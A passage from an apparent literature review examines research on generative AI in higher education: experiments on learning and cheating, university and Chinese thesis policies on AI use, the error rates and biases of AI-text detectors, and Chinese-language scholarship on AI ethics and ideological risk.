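Whether students broke the rules is not a measure of how much they learned, so the fear of lost thinking needs its own evidence. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly chose which of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont could use AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They then took a test without help. About a week later, 205 of them returned for another unaided test and essay.

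Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). A gain of that size would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later they led by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The evidence for this second gain is weaker, with a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests had only five and ten questions respectively, so each gain amounts to less than half a question.

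Some students in the experiment also cheated, and those with AI access were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test. Leaving out everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating cannot explain the second result.

How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most asked it to explain things, and this group was still ahead of the students without AI a week later. Those who had it do the work for them handed in essays rated 1.5 standard deviations better at first, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than anyone else's. This contrast is suggestive at best, because only 9 percent of the AI users, probably six or seven people, were in the second group, and students chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

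An experiment in Turkish high schools gave a less favorable result. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 students and gave some of them GPT-4 for math practice over a semester. According to Rismanchian and colleagues, unrestricted access improved students' practice results by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17 percent. Contractor and Reyes report that students whose version gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than those with the unrestricted version.

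Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered students toward using the same AI tool as a tutor. The steering raised later test scores in four of them. In Chinese secondary schools, Strömberg and colleagues found that students who used AI and finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as classmates without it scored the same as those classmates. An earlier review by Zirar, which Badger (2026) summarizes, warned that relying exclusively and uncritically on language models can be harmful.

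The time students save is therefore important, but the Middlebury experiment provides little evidence about it, because most of its students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. At home, a student can stop when the chatbot has finished. The ALEKS data are more informative because they come from ordinary study over several years. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent of the answers would otherwise have been correct, that is a drop to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent, presumably because many students had help.

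The result from supervised tests is much less certain than the fall in study time. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The learning times and test answers also come from separate datasets, so nobody has shown that the students who hurried through practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and has a commercial interest in supervised testing, although only a company like this could have supplied ten years of records.

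These studies measure how well students learned algebra or the basics of gene editing, not how well they reason about a new problem, so none of them shows that students are losing the ability to think. They also cannot show what happens to someone who, from the age of twelve, never writes a first draft without AI. A longer experiment would need students willing to avoid AI for years, but more than 80 percent of students at Middlebury already used it by 2025.

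Newer AI systems may also change the results. Contractor and Reyes gave students GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best systems. Newer systems should be better tutors, but in their theoretical model, a student delegates an essay once the AI's version is good enough compared with the student's own. More students would then delegate as AI improves, and the average gain could shrink or become a loss.

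### China, access and foreign technology

Chinese scholars discuss cheating too, but usually as one risk among many in a national plan to modernize education. In *Current Status of Application and Development Roadmap of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Chen (2025) searched CNKI for articles on generative AI in Chinese higher education. They found 463 and kept 344 after removing irrelevant and low-quality work. The first 61 appeared in 2023, then 225 in 2024 and 58 in the first ten weeks of 2025.

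The ten most frequent keywords include "ideological and political education" (14 uses), "university libraries" (10) and "challenges" (9), but no word for cheating or plagiarism. "Plagiarism" and "academic integrity" do appear among the core keywords of a broader theme, alongside "ideological security".

Zhang and Chen conclude that the field has turned from applying the technology to reflecting on its ethics, but their figures give this little support. They looked for keyword bursts, which are sudden rises in how often a keyword appears. The burst for "academic ethics" had a strength of only 0.52, compared with 3.34 for "artificial intelligence" and 2.61 for "digital transformation". All the bursts fell in 2023, the first year of this literature, so they cannot show a later change. The turn may still be real, since Zhang and Chen also describe more varied work from 2024 onward, but they do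 not count how many articles discussed ethics each year.

The dangers they list include leaked student data, biased algorithms, dishonest coursework, and a dependence on AI that could weaken critical thinking and creativity. They worry less about teachers losing authority than Williamson and colleagues did. They expect teaching to become a three-way relationship between teacher, student and machine, and want people to remain in charge of it. The article opens with the education minister's 2024 call to integrate AI into teaching and with a national education plan, so it documents the government's influence on scholars.

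Dependence on foreign technology is mostly implicit in the article. Zhang and Chen praise DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as better than earlier models at generating content, and name eight universities that had adopted it, including Tsinghua and Zhejiang. Other scholars discuss dependence explicitly. Bearman and colleagues cite Michael Kwet on "digital colonialism", Kwet's term for the power of American technology companies over poorer countries. On this view, even a university whose students never cheat can depend on a foreign company that sets the prices and keeps the data.

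Zhang and Chen also mention the digital divide, but their proposed remedy, more transparent technology and less biased algorithms, would not help a student who has no access to a good model. Chirikov takes access more seriously. In the American survey, low-income students, women and students from underrepresented racial groups used AI less, and Chirikov told Kapoor that this was "even more important than the cheating part". The concern is that richer students will pay for better tools and gain an advantage with employers. This partly conflicts with the fear of lost thinking, since students who use AI less might also learn more, depending on how the others use it.

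Concern about cheating extends beyond the West. Besides the Vietnamese survey, Daluma and Aclao (2026), in *Cheating, Chatbots, and Change*, mapped research on academic integrity and generative AI from the Philippines. In Quebec, Papi and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI and assessment in French, with a search that included "tricherie" (cheating) and "plagiat" (plagiarism). An article on exams could qualify without either word, so the search did not require articles to frame AI in terms of cheating. They accepted only work in English or French, which excluded everything Latin American scholars had written in Spanish or Portuguese.

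## University rules on generative AI

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the University of Hong Kong became the first university in the city to ban it. The ban lasted until August, when the university gave students and staff free AI tools with a limit of 20 prompts a month, as Su (2026) recounts in *Academic Integrity in the AI Era*, a lecture for Xiamen University's library. Sciences Po in France and RV University in India also began with temporary bans, but many universities now have more detailed rules. These may require students to disclose their use of AI, explain their work in an interview, or submit it to software that estimates how much of it AI wrote.

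### What the policies treat as the problem

For *A critical review of GenAI policies in higher education assessment*, Luo (2024) searched the websites of the top 20 universities in the QS World University Rankings in November 2023 and found policies at 19 of them. The study uses Carol Bacchi's method, "What's the problem represented to be?", which infers how a policy defines a problem from the solution it proposes. For example, punishing "at-risk" teenagers implies that the risk is their own failing, while giving them more support implies that it comes from a lack of resources. Luo coded the content of the policies, then examined the main problem they present, their assumptions and omissions, and the possible effects of this framing.

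The policies mention unreliable output and unequal access to AI, but they focus mainly on the risk that students will submit work that is not their own. One states that students must be "authors of their own work". Another treats consulting AI like getting help from another person, unless the instructor has clearly stated otherwise. A third recommends inviting randomly selected students to an "authenticity interview" about how they approached an assignment.

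Luo objects that these rules assume a clear boundary between a student's thinking and the AI's contribution. That boundary is unclear when a student revises an argument after a chatbot criticizes it, but clear when a student submits an essay generated from a single prompt. Luo searched only for policies on assessment, where universities have to certify who did the work, so originality was likely to be the most prominent concern.

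For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of the ten top-ranked universities in each of six regions, in English and local languages, until January 20, 2024. They found suitable documents at 41 of the 60 universities but excluded one because they had trouble accessing its website. Of the 40 universities they analyzed, ten were in Oceania, but only four were in Asia and three in Latin America.

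Two researchers drew up a list of themes and independently coded ten of the documents. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80 percent of documents and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. That is just below the threshold of 0.61, so the team would have discussed the theme, refined its description and coded it again.

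All 40 universities stressed academic integrity, but 38 also presented AI as a way to improve teaching, and 33 wanted students to learn to use it well. Twenty-five addressed privacy and security, but only ten addressed equity and support for diverse needs. The counts don't show how strict the rules are, because a ban and a requirement to acknowledge AI use would both count as concern for integrity.

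Other studies looked more directly at how strict the rules are. McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, found that 73 of 116 American research universities encouraged the use of generative AI. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, coded 91 policies from a collection maintained by Western University and found "total prohibition" in 14. Each policy could receive several codes, so some of the 14 may prohibit AI only in certain situations.

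Parker and colleagues studied 343 universities in five countries and found that many leave the decision on generative AI to individual teachers, according to *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026). That paper objects that catalogs of policies do not test what readers would conclude about the same disputed behavior under different rules. HKU Common Core's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* (2025) describes interviews with 58 students and 12 teachers. It reports that one class banned the grammar checker Grammarly while AI-generated essays went undetected in another, and that some students received penalties for work they had written themselves.

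*What UK university AI policies actually do* (Illingworth, 2026), a study of 96 British institutions, gives the harshest assessment. Illingworth writes that most of the policies use the language of education but work as compliance instruments: "They promise critical thinking but deliver audit trails." The criticism is fair when no teacher uses the paperwork for teaching, but records such as saved drafts can also help an honest student answer a false accusation.

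### Rules from Madrid to South Africa

The Madrid researchers designed a framework for their own university by comparing other universities' policies and using participatory design, in which the people affected help shape the result. They favor redesigning assessment over relying on detection. They started from a framework by the education researcher Chan, which divides AI policy into pedagogical, ethical and operational matters. The policies they compared covered teaching and integrity much more fully than operational matters such as budgets and infrastructure. This is a practical weakness, since a university that replaces essays with oral exams has to pay for the examiners' time. The paper presents a framework that the university can implement, but it does not establish that Madrid's students already have to follow it.

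Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico's *Graduate School Guidelines for the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took effect in the spring term and carries a revision date of February 17. Its stated purpose is the "ethical and transparent use" of AI tools, and the stated risk is to academic integrity. It applies to students, teachers and researchers, including professors who use AI to evaluate theses.

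Two policies that Jin's team quotes, both online by January 2024, are more hopeful. Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile suggests telling students where AI can add value, such as finding errors in computer code or brainstorming research topics. North-West University in South Africa is concerned about who benefits from AI, which neither a ban nor a detector would address. It notes that AI in African languages is "scarce at present", but expects the technology to improve as people share more data in these languages, leading to "a fair(er) balance" between the Global North and South.

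### Limits on AI text in Chinese theses

Many Chinese universities set a numerical limit on AI-generated text in theses. In a notice dated October 23, 2025, Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics required all graduate theses to be tested for such text. The share that software attributes to AI may not exceed 15 percent for a doctoral thesis, 20 percent for a full-time master's thesis and 25 percent for a part-time one. The limits took effect on a trial basis on January 1, 2026. Students who exceed them must revise the thesis and have it tested again before it can go to outside reviewers.

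The same notice requires authors to produce the main arguments, data, analysis and conclusions themselves. The 15 percent limit is a poor check on this, because a student could have AI write the whole conclusion and stay below it, or do all the research, let AI polish the prose, and exceed it.

Limits on AI-generated text in theses vary widely. Sichuan University allows 20 percent in the humanities and 15 percent in science, engineering and medicine, while three other universities allow 40 percent, according to China Newsweek's *Graduates Are Busy Proving That Humans Wrote Their Theses* (2026). Beijing Normal University (2026) tests every undergraduate thesis, and students who have no good reason for failing to submit theirs for testing cannot defend it that year.

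Huazhong University of Science and Technology (2025) has a more sensible procedure. Its notice of April 1, 2025 lets departments set their own thresholds for AI-detection scores, and a score above the threshold leads to a human review or an ethics inquiry. The notice also recommends banning the use of AI to write literature reviews and conclusions, but allowing it for literature searches and formatting references. Xi'an Jiaotong University (2025) requires the supervisor's consent and forbids students to paste AI text directly into a thesis. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College requires students to disclose their use of AI and keep records of it. In December 2025, the college was still looking for an AI detector authoritative enough to use.

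On May 14, 2026, the Chinese Society of Academic Degrees and Graduate Education issued a national guide to AI tools in graduate theses that sets no percentage limit. Students may use AI for tasks such as gathering information, processing data and improving their wording, but they must supply the core arguments and original contributions themselves. They must also attach an "AI use statement" that names each tool and its purpose, and examiners should normally question them about it at the thesis defense. The guide warns that overreliance could weaken independent thinking, a fear also common in education research. It leaves detailed rules to universities, so they can keep their own percentage limits.

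### How detectors work and why they make mistakes

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and estimates how probable each token was, given the preceding ones. The average surprise, or entropy, of a text with N tokens is

H = −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens)

and its perplexity is e^H. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Text from language models usually has lower perplexity than human writing, because models tend to choose probable words. Other detectors are classifiers, which learn to tell the two apart from labeled examples.

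*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors can't cite evidence that a teacher could check, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied. Careful writing that uses common words may look just like AI-generated text.

This problem became widely known through Liang and colleagues' *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English exam and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61 percent of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated, compared with 5 percent of the American students' essays. The detectors flagged fewer of the Chinese students' essays as AI-generated after ChatGPT reworded them to sound more native, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding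 Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

Error rates like these would make a detector useless as evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students submit AI-written essays and a detector catches 160 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 40 of the 800 honest students, or one in five of everyone it flags. With a rate of 61 percent, it flags 488 honest students, or about three-quarters of everyone it flags.

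But the two groups in the 2023 comparison also differed in age and wrote on different topics, so it can't isolate the effect of language background. The detection company Turnitin replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin has an obvious interest in this answer, although short texts do give any detector less evidence.

Later tests complicate the original finding. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) examined 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and in a version corrected by a professional editor. For unedited documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate was above 88 percent for six of the 13 detectors tested and below 1 percent for four. Editing reduced false positives from 16.7 to 7.6 percent for one detector but raised them from 25.2 to 31.6 percent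 for another.

These results are evidence against the claim that non-native English always looks AI-generated to detectors. The study had no comparable papers by native speakers, so it cannot measure bias between the two groups. The researchers ran every detector on its default settings, and a detector that flags nearly everything is unsuitable for such documents.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector. Non-native essays had higher entropy than essays by native schoolchildren (3.48 against 3.19). A small vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and the researchers think the mistakes matter more in Czech because its word forms are complex. Their measure still reproduced the earlier pattern on the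 English essays from 2023, so the difference between the languages is probably real.

The Czech study's simplest detector also flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts published in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers had trained it mainly on newspapers and magazines, with some books, and academic abstracts are much more formulaic. When universities test theses, the difference between academic and everyday prose may therefore cause more false accusations than the writers' native language does.

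Chinese students report that AI detectors flag work written without AI and miss work written with it. An English major at Zhengzhou University told the Economic Observer that theses in English are more likely to get high AI scores, in an article republished by Huxiu as *This Year's Graduates Are Busy Distancing Their Theses From AI* (2026). A student at Huazhong got a score of 36 percent for a thesis he said he had written himself, while several classmates who had used AI scored close to zero. These accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the test can miss students who used AI.

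In *Graduates Match Wits With AI Detection* (Li, Zhu and Li, 2026), China Youth Daily reported a test of three Chinese-language detectors on abstracts of medical reviews. The three agreed on only 40 to 80 percent of the texts. They were fairly good at recognizing text written by AI, but often wrong about text that AI had only polished. One student's unchanged thesis went from an AI score of about 10 percent to 44 percent after a software update, which put it over her university's 25 percent limit. China Newsweek describes a thesis that scored 2 percent on one platform and 60 percent on another. The choice of software can therefore matter more than whether a university sets its limit at 15 or 40 percent.

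The tests also affect how students write. A lecturer at Guizhou Minzu University rewrote three of a student's paragraphs by hand to tighten the argument, and the detector gave them a score of 68 percent. She now advises students to make their final drafts less polished and more conversational. A master's student at Liaoning University spent more than 800 yuan on repeated tests and help lowering his score. In China Youth Daily's *AI Makes Papers Easier to Write* (2026), scholars and a journal editor warn against treating a score as proof of misconduct. One adds that any punishment requires sufficient evidence and a chance for the accused to respond.

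### Where the rules came from

Universities openly learn from each other's AI policies. Lanzhou's notice states that it draws on "effective practices" at other universities, without naming them. The University of Texas at Austin's *AI Authorship for Graduate Education* reports that a working group there reviewed the policies of 18 peer institutions, including Columbia. Finding out what the group adopted would require comparing those policies with the final rules. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026) measures how closely business schools' AI policies resemble those of their own universities. Researchers could use the same method to look for copying between universities.

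The influence of education research is easier to document in frameworks and national reviews than in the rules students have to follow. The Madrid team built on Chan's work. In Ireland, an evidence review for the Higher Education Authority (HEA, 2025) bases its advice on "what the literature and sectoral consultation now suggest", and criticizes assessment that rewards the finished product and gives too little evidence of how students produced it. Research clearly informed the advice in both cases, but neither case shows that any university changed a rule because of it.

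The Chinese rules are mostly based on law. Beijing Normal University cites two national laws and three education ministry orders. The national guide cites laws and regulations but no research, and Lanzhou and Huazhong cite no research either. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (2025) reports that an earlier study of leading Asian universities found "weak empirical support" for their policies.

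Legal risk would explain why universities use detectors that their teachers distrust. Bi (2026), in *Theses Have an AI Defense Line*, argues that a university could face legal liability and damage to its reputation if it awarded degrees for theses written entirely by AI. Bi, an education professor in Jiangxi, cites no internal documents, but the laws cited by Beijing Normal University are consistent with this explanation.

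Scholars have some access to rule-making in China. An association for graduate education is behind the national guide, though that does not show which research, if any, shaped the text. DI-IDEA, an alliance hosted by Peking University, has also written advice for universities. Its *Guide to the Boundaries of AI Applications in Higher Education 2.0* (2025) lists eight kinds of risk, including threats to fairness and academic integrity. In other cases, scholarship came after the rules. Liu (2026), in *The Compliance Boundaries of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Involvement in Degree Thesis Creation*, distinguishes four kinds of AI use and argues against treating them all as misconduct. A year earlier, Huazhong had encouraged its departments to sort uses into prohibited, limited, encouraged and open.

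The clearest evidence of influence on a Chinese law points to legislators. A draft of the Degree Law listed "AI ghostwriting" among the grounds for revoking a degree, but the final version mentions only ghostwriting. Su quotes one legislator who asked whether the draft implied that ghostwriting by humans was acceptable, and another who urged caution because the technology was so new. The final text is what both wanted, although others may have asked for the same change. Su also quotes Li Fengliang, an education professor at Tsinghua University, who suggested that lawmakers may have dropped the reference to AI because it can be a useful research assistant. Li was interpreting the change after the fact, so the comment is not evidence that education scholars caused it.

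There is even less evidence that UNESCO has influenced university rules. It published guidance on generative AI in education and research in 2023, but Luo notes that such international guidelines focus on issues like national regulation and digital poverty, and less on assessment. They therefore give universities little to copy when deciding whether students may use AI in essays. The Lanzhou and Huazhong notices and the Chinese national guide never mention UNESCO. Only drafts or committee minutes would show whether a university followed UNESCO's advice without naming it.

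## AI risk in Chinese-language journals

Chinese scholars have written a great deal about the dangers of AI, mostly in Chinese-language journals that Western reviews of the debate rarely cover. European readers would recognize many of their concerns, such as privacy and discrimination, but would be less familiar with "ideological risk", the danger that AI will weaken the beliefs that the Chinese state promotes.

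### The debate before ChatGPT

*AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reviews 262 articles published before ChatGPT existed. Zhu, who works at the University of Turku in Finland, searched CNKI for the Chinese term for "AI ethics", limiting the search to 2011 to 2020 and to journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), a selective list. The search returned 328 articles, and Zhu excluded 66 as irrelevant. Of the 328, 289 dated from 2020 and only three from before 2019, so the review mostly covers work from 2020.

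Zhu read the articles line by line and recorded the ethical issues they raised, the scandals they mentioned, the solutions they proposed, the guidelines they cited, and their authors' gender and affiliation. An article could raise several issues. These were the ten most common:

| Issue | Count | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Personal data, surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Price discrimination, unequal access to AI, monopolies |
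| Human agency | 88 | AI as a moral agent, AI that surpasses people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Who answers for a driverless car's accident |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, war, hostile propaganda |
| Freedom | 49 | A shrinking range of opinions |
| Autonomy | 42 | Dependence on AI, such as robots as companions |
| Unemployment | 41 | Job losses |
| Legality | 39 | AI's place in criminal and intellectual property law |
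| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms that nobody can inspect |

The articles on equality often discussed "big data backstabbing", in which online shops use customer profiles to charge people different prices for the same product, but mentioned sexism and racism only briefly. Nearly half of the security codes concerned national security, including an AI arms race and the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) by terrorists or hostile foreign powers. National security was a secondary concern in this literature, with fewer than 25 codes, about a quarter of the number for privacy.

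Reading the articles in full affected the results. For example, very few authors used the word "freedom". They wrote instead about "information cocoons", meaning that algorithms show people only opinions they already hold, and Zhu counted this as a concern about freedom. A keyword map would probably have missed this concern. But Zhu does not report that a second reader checked the coding, and another reader might have distinguished freedom from autonomy differently.

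The high count for human agency shows that speculative questions were common, such as whether a person could marry an AI. In answering them, some authors insisted that ethics must put humans first. Others, such as Song Bing, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism do not place humans at the center, and that Chinese people are therefore less afraid of AI as a moral agent. Zhu is rightly cautious about this claim, because two studies of Chinese social media reached different conclusions about how critically people discuss AI.

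### Foreign scandals and domestic silence

Only 120 of the articles mentioned a real scandal or controversy, and most of these involved foreign companies. Google came up 41 times, Facebook 32 and Microsoft 21, compared with eight for ByteDance, seven for the dating and social media company Momo and five for the search company Baidu. The most common cases were Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo (28 mentions), Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which made discriminatory remarks (19), and the robot Sophia, which received Saudi citizenship (15). AlphaGo and Sophia were spectacles more than cases of harm. A fatal accident involving an Uber self-driving car came up only eight times.

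Zhu also found very little discussion of the Chinese government's own systems, such as facial recognition for surveillance and the social credit system, which Federspiel and colleagues criticized from abroad. Scholars may have avoided domestic cases to stay out of controversy, or journals may have rejected articles about them. Zhu quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who wrote in an article that censors later removed that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticize society's problems.

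Fame may be a simpler explanation for part of the imbalance. AlphaGo and Facebook's scandals were known worldwide, and European scholars probably cite them more than Momo too. Zhu has no comparison group to settle this. But fame cannot explain the absence of social credit, which is at least as well known abroad as Sophia, so avoidance or censorship is more likely in that case.

Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars prefer binding law to voluntary principles. Proposals for new legislation numbered 69, compared with 52 for ethical principles. This difference is modest, especially since an article could recommend both. The most common proposal, with 73, was structural reform, which included ethics committees, audits of algorithms and penalties for misuse. International cooperation was the least common, with 23.

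Authors' choice of guidelines suggests that they were not simply repeating official Chinese documents. They cited the European Union's data protection law 43 times and its guidelines for trustworthy AI 40 times, but the Chinese government's governance principles only 21 times. They mentioned Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, 37 times.

The authors came from 198 institutions, and Tsinghua produced the most articles. Men were first authors of 63 percent of the articles, but male and female authors had the same three leading concerns. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural sciences, mathematics or engineering, so nearly all the articles are non-specialist literature. Zhu regrets this shortage, but the choice of a social science index made it likely.

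### Comparisons with Europe and the rest of the world

The literature grew quickly after Zhu's search. *Research Status, Frontier Evolution and Governance Countermeasures of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* analyzed 1,365 CNKI articles on AI ethics from 2014 to 2024. *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, used a language model to read 844 articles from CNKI and 598 English-language articles from Web of Science by authors in the European Union, all from 2015 to 2024. The Chinese set included 139 articles from a science index, which corrects one weakness of Zhu's review.

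The model, GPT-4o-mini, received each article with a list of 29 topics and answered "yes" or "no" for each one. To check its answers, Jiang coded 78 of the articles by hand. The comparison used two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of articles discussing a topic that the model found. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

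F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On public education, the thesis reports that the model found every relevant article (recall 1.0), but about six in seven of its "yes" answers were wrong (precision 0.14). Its F1 score was 0.25.

Jiang divided the articles into eight groups by region, field and period, and scored every topic in every group. Jiang counted an F1 above 0.65 as good, and 72.8 percent of the scores met this standard. The worst group was recent Chinese social science, which had an average F1 of 0.38 and contains 568 of the 844 Chinese articles. Jiang also reports that 68.9 percent of the scores for 2020 to 2024 were good, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 0.40 or less in three of that period's four groups. The averages may cover only the topics that scored badly. Each group also had at most ten hand-coded articles, too few for a reliable error rate.

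Jiang left out the three worst topics and tried to correct the others by counting each "yes" as 1, multiplying it by the model's accuracy on that topic in that group, and rounding the result. Every "yes" therefore stays a "yes" at an accuracy of 0.8 but becomes a "no" at 0.4. This procedure can delete a topic from a group, but it cannot remove individual errors.

With these reservations, the main findings are plausible. Articles from both regions often discuss privacy and human autonomy. Chinese articles place more emphasis on security and on AI becoming uncontrollable, while EU articles emphasize transparency, fairness and inclusion more. Chinese authors rely more on legislation, which agrees with Zhu's result, while EU authors more often propose human oversight and ethical product design. Jiang charts these differences but does not test whether they could be due to chance.

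The evidence for the reported changes over time is much weaker. Jiang writes that EU scholars have become less worried about uncontrollable AI, but only 23 of the EU articles date from before 2020. Similarly, the finding that Chinese scientists increasingly discuss severe harms depends on a comparison with 14 early articles.

Jiang attributes the Chinese emphasis on security to Confucianism, which the thesis describes as valuing social stability and collective interests. Jiang asserts this explanation without testing it. A test might compare mainland China with Taiwan or South Korea, which share Confucian traditions but have different political systems. The explanation is also too flexible. Jiang credits Confucian concern for the people when Chinese social scientists discuss the public more than Chinese scientists do, and Confucian harmony when the scientists become more interested in the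 public. Government priorities, which the thesis also discusses, could explain the emphasis on security at least as well.

*Research progress in AI ethics risk based on CiteSpace* (Li and Shou, 2024) used CiteSpace, a program that maps keywords and citations, to compare research in CNKI, a Chinese database, with research in Web of Science, an international one. The Chinese research concentrated on ethics in education, ethical risk and governance, while the international research focused more on medical ethics, mental health and applications of AI. Li and Shou also found that Chinese work had shifted from technical development toward ethical norms, with an interest in coexistence between people and machines.

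Web of Science contains many articles by Chinese medical researchers, as the Frankfurt study of medical AI found. Li and Shou's method may have counted some work of this kind as foreign, so differences between the databases may not reflect differences between countries. A similar comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance*, found that Chinese and foreign researchers emphasized different topics but largely agreed on the potential risks.

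### What "ideological risk" means

In Chinese political writing, "mainstream ideology" is a positive term for the officially endorsed ideology, whereas in English, calling a belief "ideological" is usually a criticism. The official ideology combines Marxism as the Communist Party interprets it with a list of "core socialist values". An ideological risk is anything that might reduce its authority or people's attachment to it. *Mechanism of Generation, Pattern Representation, and Governance Path of Ideological Risks* (2024) names state power, the political system and ideology as the things to protect.

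Many of these scholars work in schools of Marxism, the university departments that teach China's compulsory courses in political theory. Their field is much older than the debate about AI. Hong and Yang's *An Analysis of the Knowledge Map of Ideology in China* found 5,204 CSSCI articles on ideology from 1998 to 2016, and *Hot spots, trends and prospects of network ideology research* found 2,074 on online ideology from 1999 to 2021. Scholars who had spent years writing about the internet as an ideological battlefield could easily extend the argument to AI, and some did before ChatGPT. Liu Jianhua's *Ideological Attributes and Risks of Artificial Intelligence and the Response to It*, published in an issue dated November 1, 2022, warned that AI could weaken political leadership and social cohesion.

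Scholars in other departments have similar concerns. Zhang and Xu, who study public administration, warn that AI may alienate some users from mainstream ideology and reduce support for political institutions. In international relations, *The Impact of Generative AI on International Security* (Jia and Wang, 2025) discusses "cognitive warfare", the use of information to influence how an opponent's people think. Their argument, which does not depend on the merits of any one ideology, is that generative AI lets states produce such material quickly and cheaply, deepening hostility between countries and raising the risk of conflict.

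Ideological risk is only one part of Chinese research on AI. *A Visual Analysis of Domestic Research on Generative AI Based on CiteSpace* (2025) mapped 486 articles from leading Chinese journals. The main topics included large models, higher education and data security. The paper's abstract does not mention ideology.

### False stories and official authority

Chu (2024), in *Ideological Risks and Responses to AIGC False Narratives*, addresses the familiar problem of false statements by generative AI. Chu, who works at a school of Marxism in Anhui province, gives three causes: models compute their answers from old text and cannot fully reproduce the real world; editors and other gatekeepers no longer check what reaches the public; and Western countries use rumors as weapons, which AI makes more powerful.

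Chu worries mainly that false statements by AI could harm mainstream ideology, while medical writers who discuss the same problem worry mainly that a patient will get bad advice. Lifelike stories that mix truth and falsehood could weaken that ideology's authority, and malicious groups could use AI to manipulate what people believe. The state could also lose "discourse power", its ability to set the terms of public discussion. Chu proposes a human-centered ethics of technology, greater public awareness of the risk, stronger laws and technology that China controls.

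False stories can damage a government unfairly, but the argument assumes that official statements are true. If an official account is wrong, an accurate chatbot could weaken its authority as much as an inaccurate one, and Chu's framework offers no reason to welcome that. Better accuracy might not satisfy someone whose main concern is an ideology's standing, though it would satisfy the doctor who worries about a patient.

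### Machine consciousness as collective labor

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Generate Ideology?* (2025), Liu Weibing, an associate professor at Fudan University's School of Marxism, asks whether AI is conscious. Other authors assume that AI produces ideology, but Marxists regard ideology as a form of consciousness, so Liu has to settle this question first. Liu concludes that AI is not conscious, arguing that the methods in common use, symbolic computation and artificial neural networks, produce behavior that looks conscious without producing consciousness. Liu therefore puts the word in quotation marks when applying it to machines.

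Liu uses an idea from Marx's *Capital* to explain why AI appears to think by itself. Marx described a factory's workforce as a "collective worker", many people who each perform one function in making a product that a craftsman would make alone. Liu argues that AI extends this division of labor to thinking. Data annotators select and label examples, which already involves judgments about what things mean. Engineers design the algorithms that sort the data and find patterns, and training combines the work of both groups into a model. A chatbot's answer is therefore the product of the combined mental labor of people its users never meet.

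Liu's argument is one of the most thorough alternatives to anthropomorphic framing in any of these literatures, because it explains why the machine seems to have a mind and includes the people that framing leaves out. It centers on labor, one of the social conditions of AI development that Bareis and colleagues criticized articles on existential risk for omitting.

However, a machine's origin in other people's labor does not settle whether it could be conscious. Liu quotes Marx's view that human consciousness is itself a social product. Liu also claims that AI cannot have intuition or sudden insight because it follows formal logic and gives determinate results. That is a poor description of language models, which usually choose words partly at random and can easily contradict themselves.

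Liu then argues that people, not the technology, create ideology through the way they use AI. A company selects data and designs algorithms to increase its profits, so its systems create artificial needs and encourage consumerism. Heavy reliance on AI also leads people to ask whether something is correct instead of whether it is good. Finally, rival political forces compete to control data, algorithms and models. As companies replace workers with AI, capital's rule over people will look like rule by machines. Liu calls this an illusion, which implies that stories about rogue AI wrongly blame the machines instead of capital.

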